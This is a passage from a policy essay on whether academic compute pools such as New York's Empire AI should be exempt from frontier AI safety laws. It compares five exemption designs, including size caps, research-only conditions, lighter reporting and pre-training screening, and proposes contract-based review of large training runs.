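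An exempt pool might also attract projects that the law would cover elsewhere. For example, a company could fund a professor's training run and take the finished weights. The incentive to do this is probably small at present. Compliance adds perhaps 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of a large run, and a company that needs thousands of chips won't want to wait behind 300 academic projects. The incentive would be much stronger if the law required a licence that took months to obtain, especially if the public machine had 100,000 chips.

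### Four narrower designs

Legislators could avoid most of these problems by exempting academic projects from fewer rules, or by setting stricter conditions for the exemption. The table compares how three projects would be treated under New York's current rule for Empire AI and under four alternatives. The projects are a very large but harmless model trained on old newspapers, an equally large joint project whose company partner keeps the weights, and a short fine-tuning job that gives a powerful open model a dangerous ability.

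| Design | Newspaper model | Joint project with a company | Dangerous fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright exemption | No duties | None for the pool, unclear for the company | No duties |
| Size cap | Full duties if above the cap | Full duties if above the cap | Missed |
| Research-only condition | No duties | Full duties once the company may use the model commercially | No duties if it is research |
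| Lighter reporting | Short report and incident reports | The same for the university, full duties for the company | Missed, unless the law counts the original training |
| Screening by the pool | Reviewed before it starts | Reviewed, including the company's role | Caught if the pool asks about the starting model |

A size cap exempts academic projects up to a set amount of training compute. The cap has to be higher than the law's ordinary threshold to have any effect, so in New York it would have to be above 10^26. It would fit better with a law that starts lower, such as Anthropic's proposed framework, which starts at 10^25. Legislators could then exempt universities between 10^25 and 10^26. The cap should apply to the model's total training compute on all machines. Otherwise a team could use up the allowance at Buffalo and continue training in Texas.

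A research-only condition needs some evidence that the work is research, and publication is one possible sign. INL, a US national laboratory in Idaho, requires users of its shared computers to do their best to publish their results. A legislator who copied this rule should require a description of the work and its findings, not the weights, because publishing the weights of a dangerous model would make matters worse. If a company later obtains the weights for its business, the exemption should end, and somebody should have to file the reports that the university did not have to file. Even then, the condition does not test whether a model is dangerous, since a study of how well a model designs viruses may be good research.

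Lighter reporting would treat a university as an ordinary frontier developer, regardless of its hospital revenue. In New York, it would have to provide the short transparency report and incident reports, but not a full safety framework. Europe's category of open-source stewards follows similar reasoning. The legislature should also require the university to protect the model weights, a duty ordinary frontier developers don't have. New York's main penalty clause doesn't cover ordinary frontier developers, but a public pool can penalize a university more simply by withdrawing its computing time, as Empire AI's terms already allow.

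Screening requires the pool to act before training begins, and much of the necessary procedure already exists. Rochester Institute of Technology approves each of its projects before the researchers can use Empire AI, and ACCESS's *Acceptable Use* policy, which governs shared academic computers in the United States, requires project leaders to vet everyone they add. These procedures control who gets access and for which project. A safety review would also have to cover what the finished model might be able to do, who will hold the weights and whether a company is paying.

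The pool could limit this review to projects that expect to use more than 10^24 operations or that start from a model already above the legal threshold. Reaching 10^24 would take all of Beta about 38 days, so few projects would qualify on size. The reviewers would often be the applicants' colleagues, working for an organisation that wants impressive results, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the member institutions, and the regulator should see the large cases. A researcher who lies on the form should answer for it. The pool should be liable only if it failed to ask or ignored the answer.

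Lighter reporting with screening would be better than New York's present rule, because the university would still have to report a theft and somebody would examine a large project before it started. New York could add screening without amending the RAISE Act. The state funds Empire AI under a contract and has to report each year on whether the consortium keeps to its terms, so it could require screening in that contract and list any very large training runs in the annual report.
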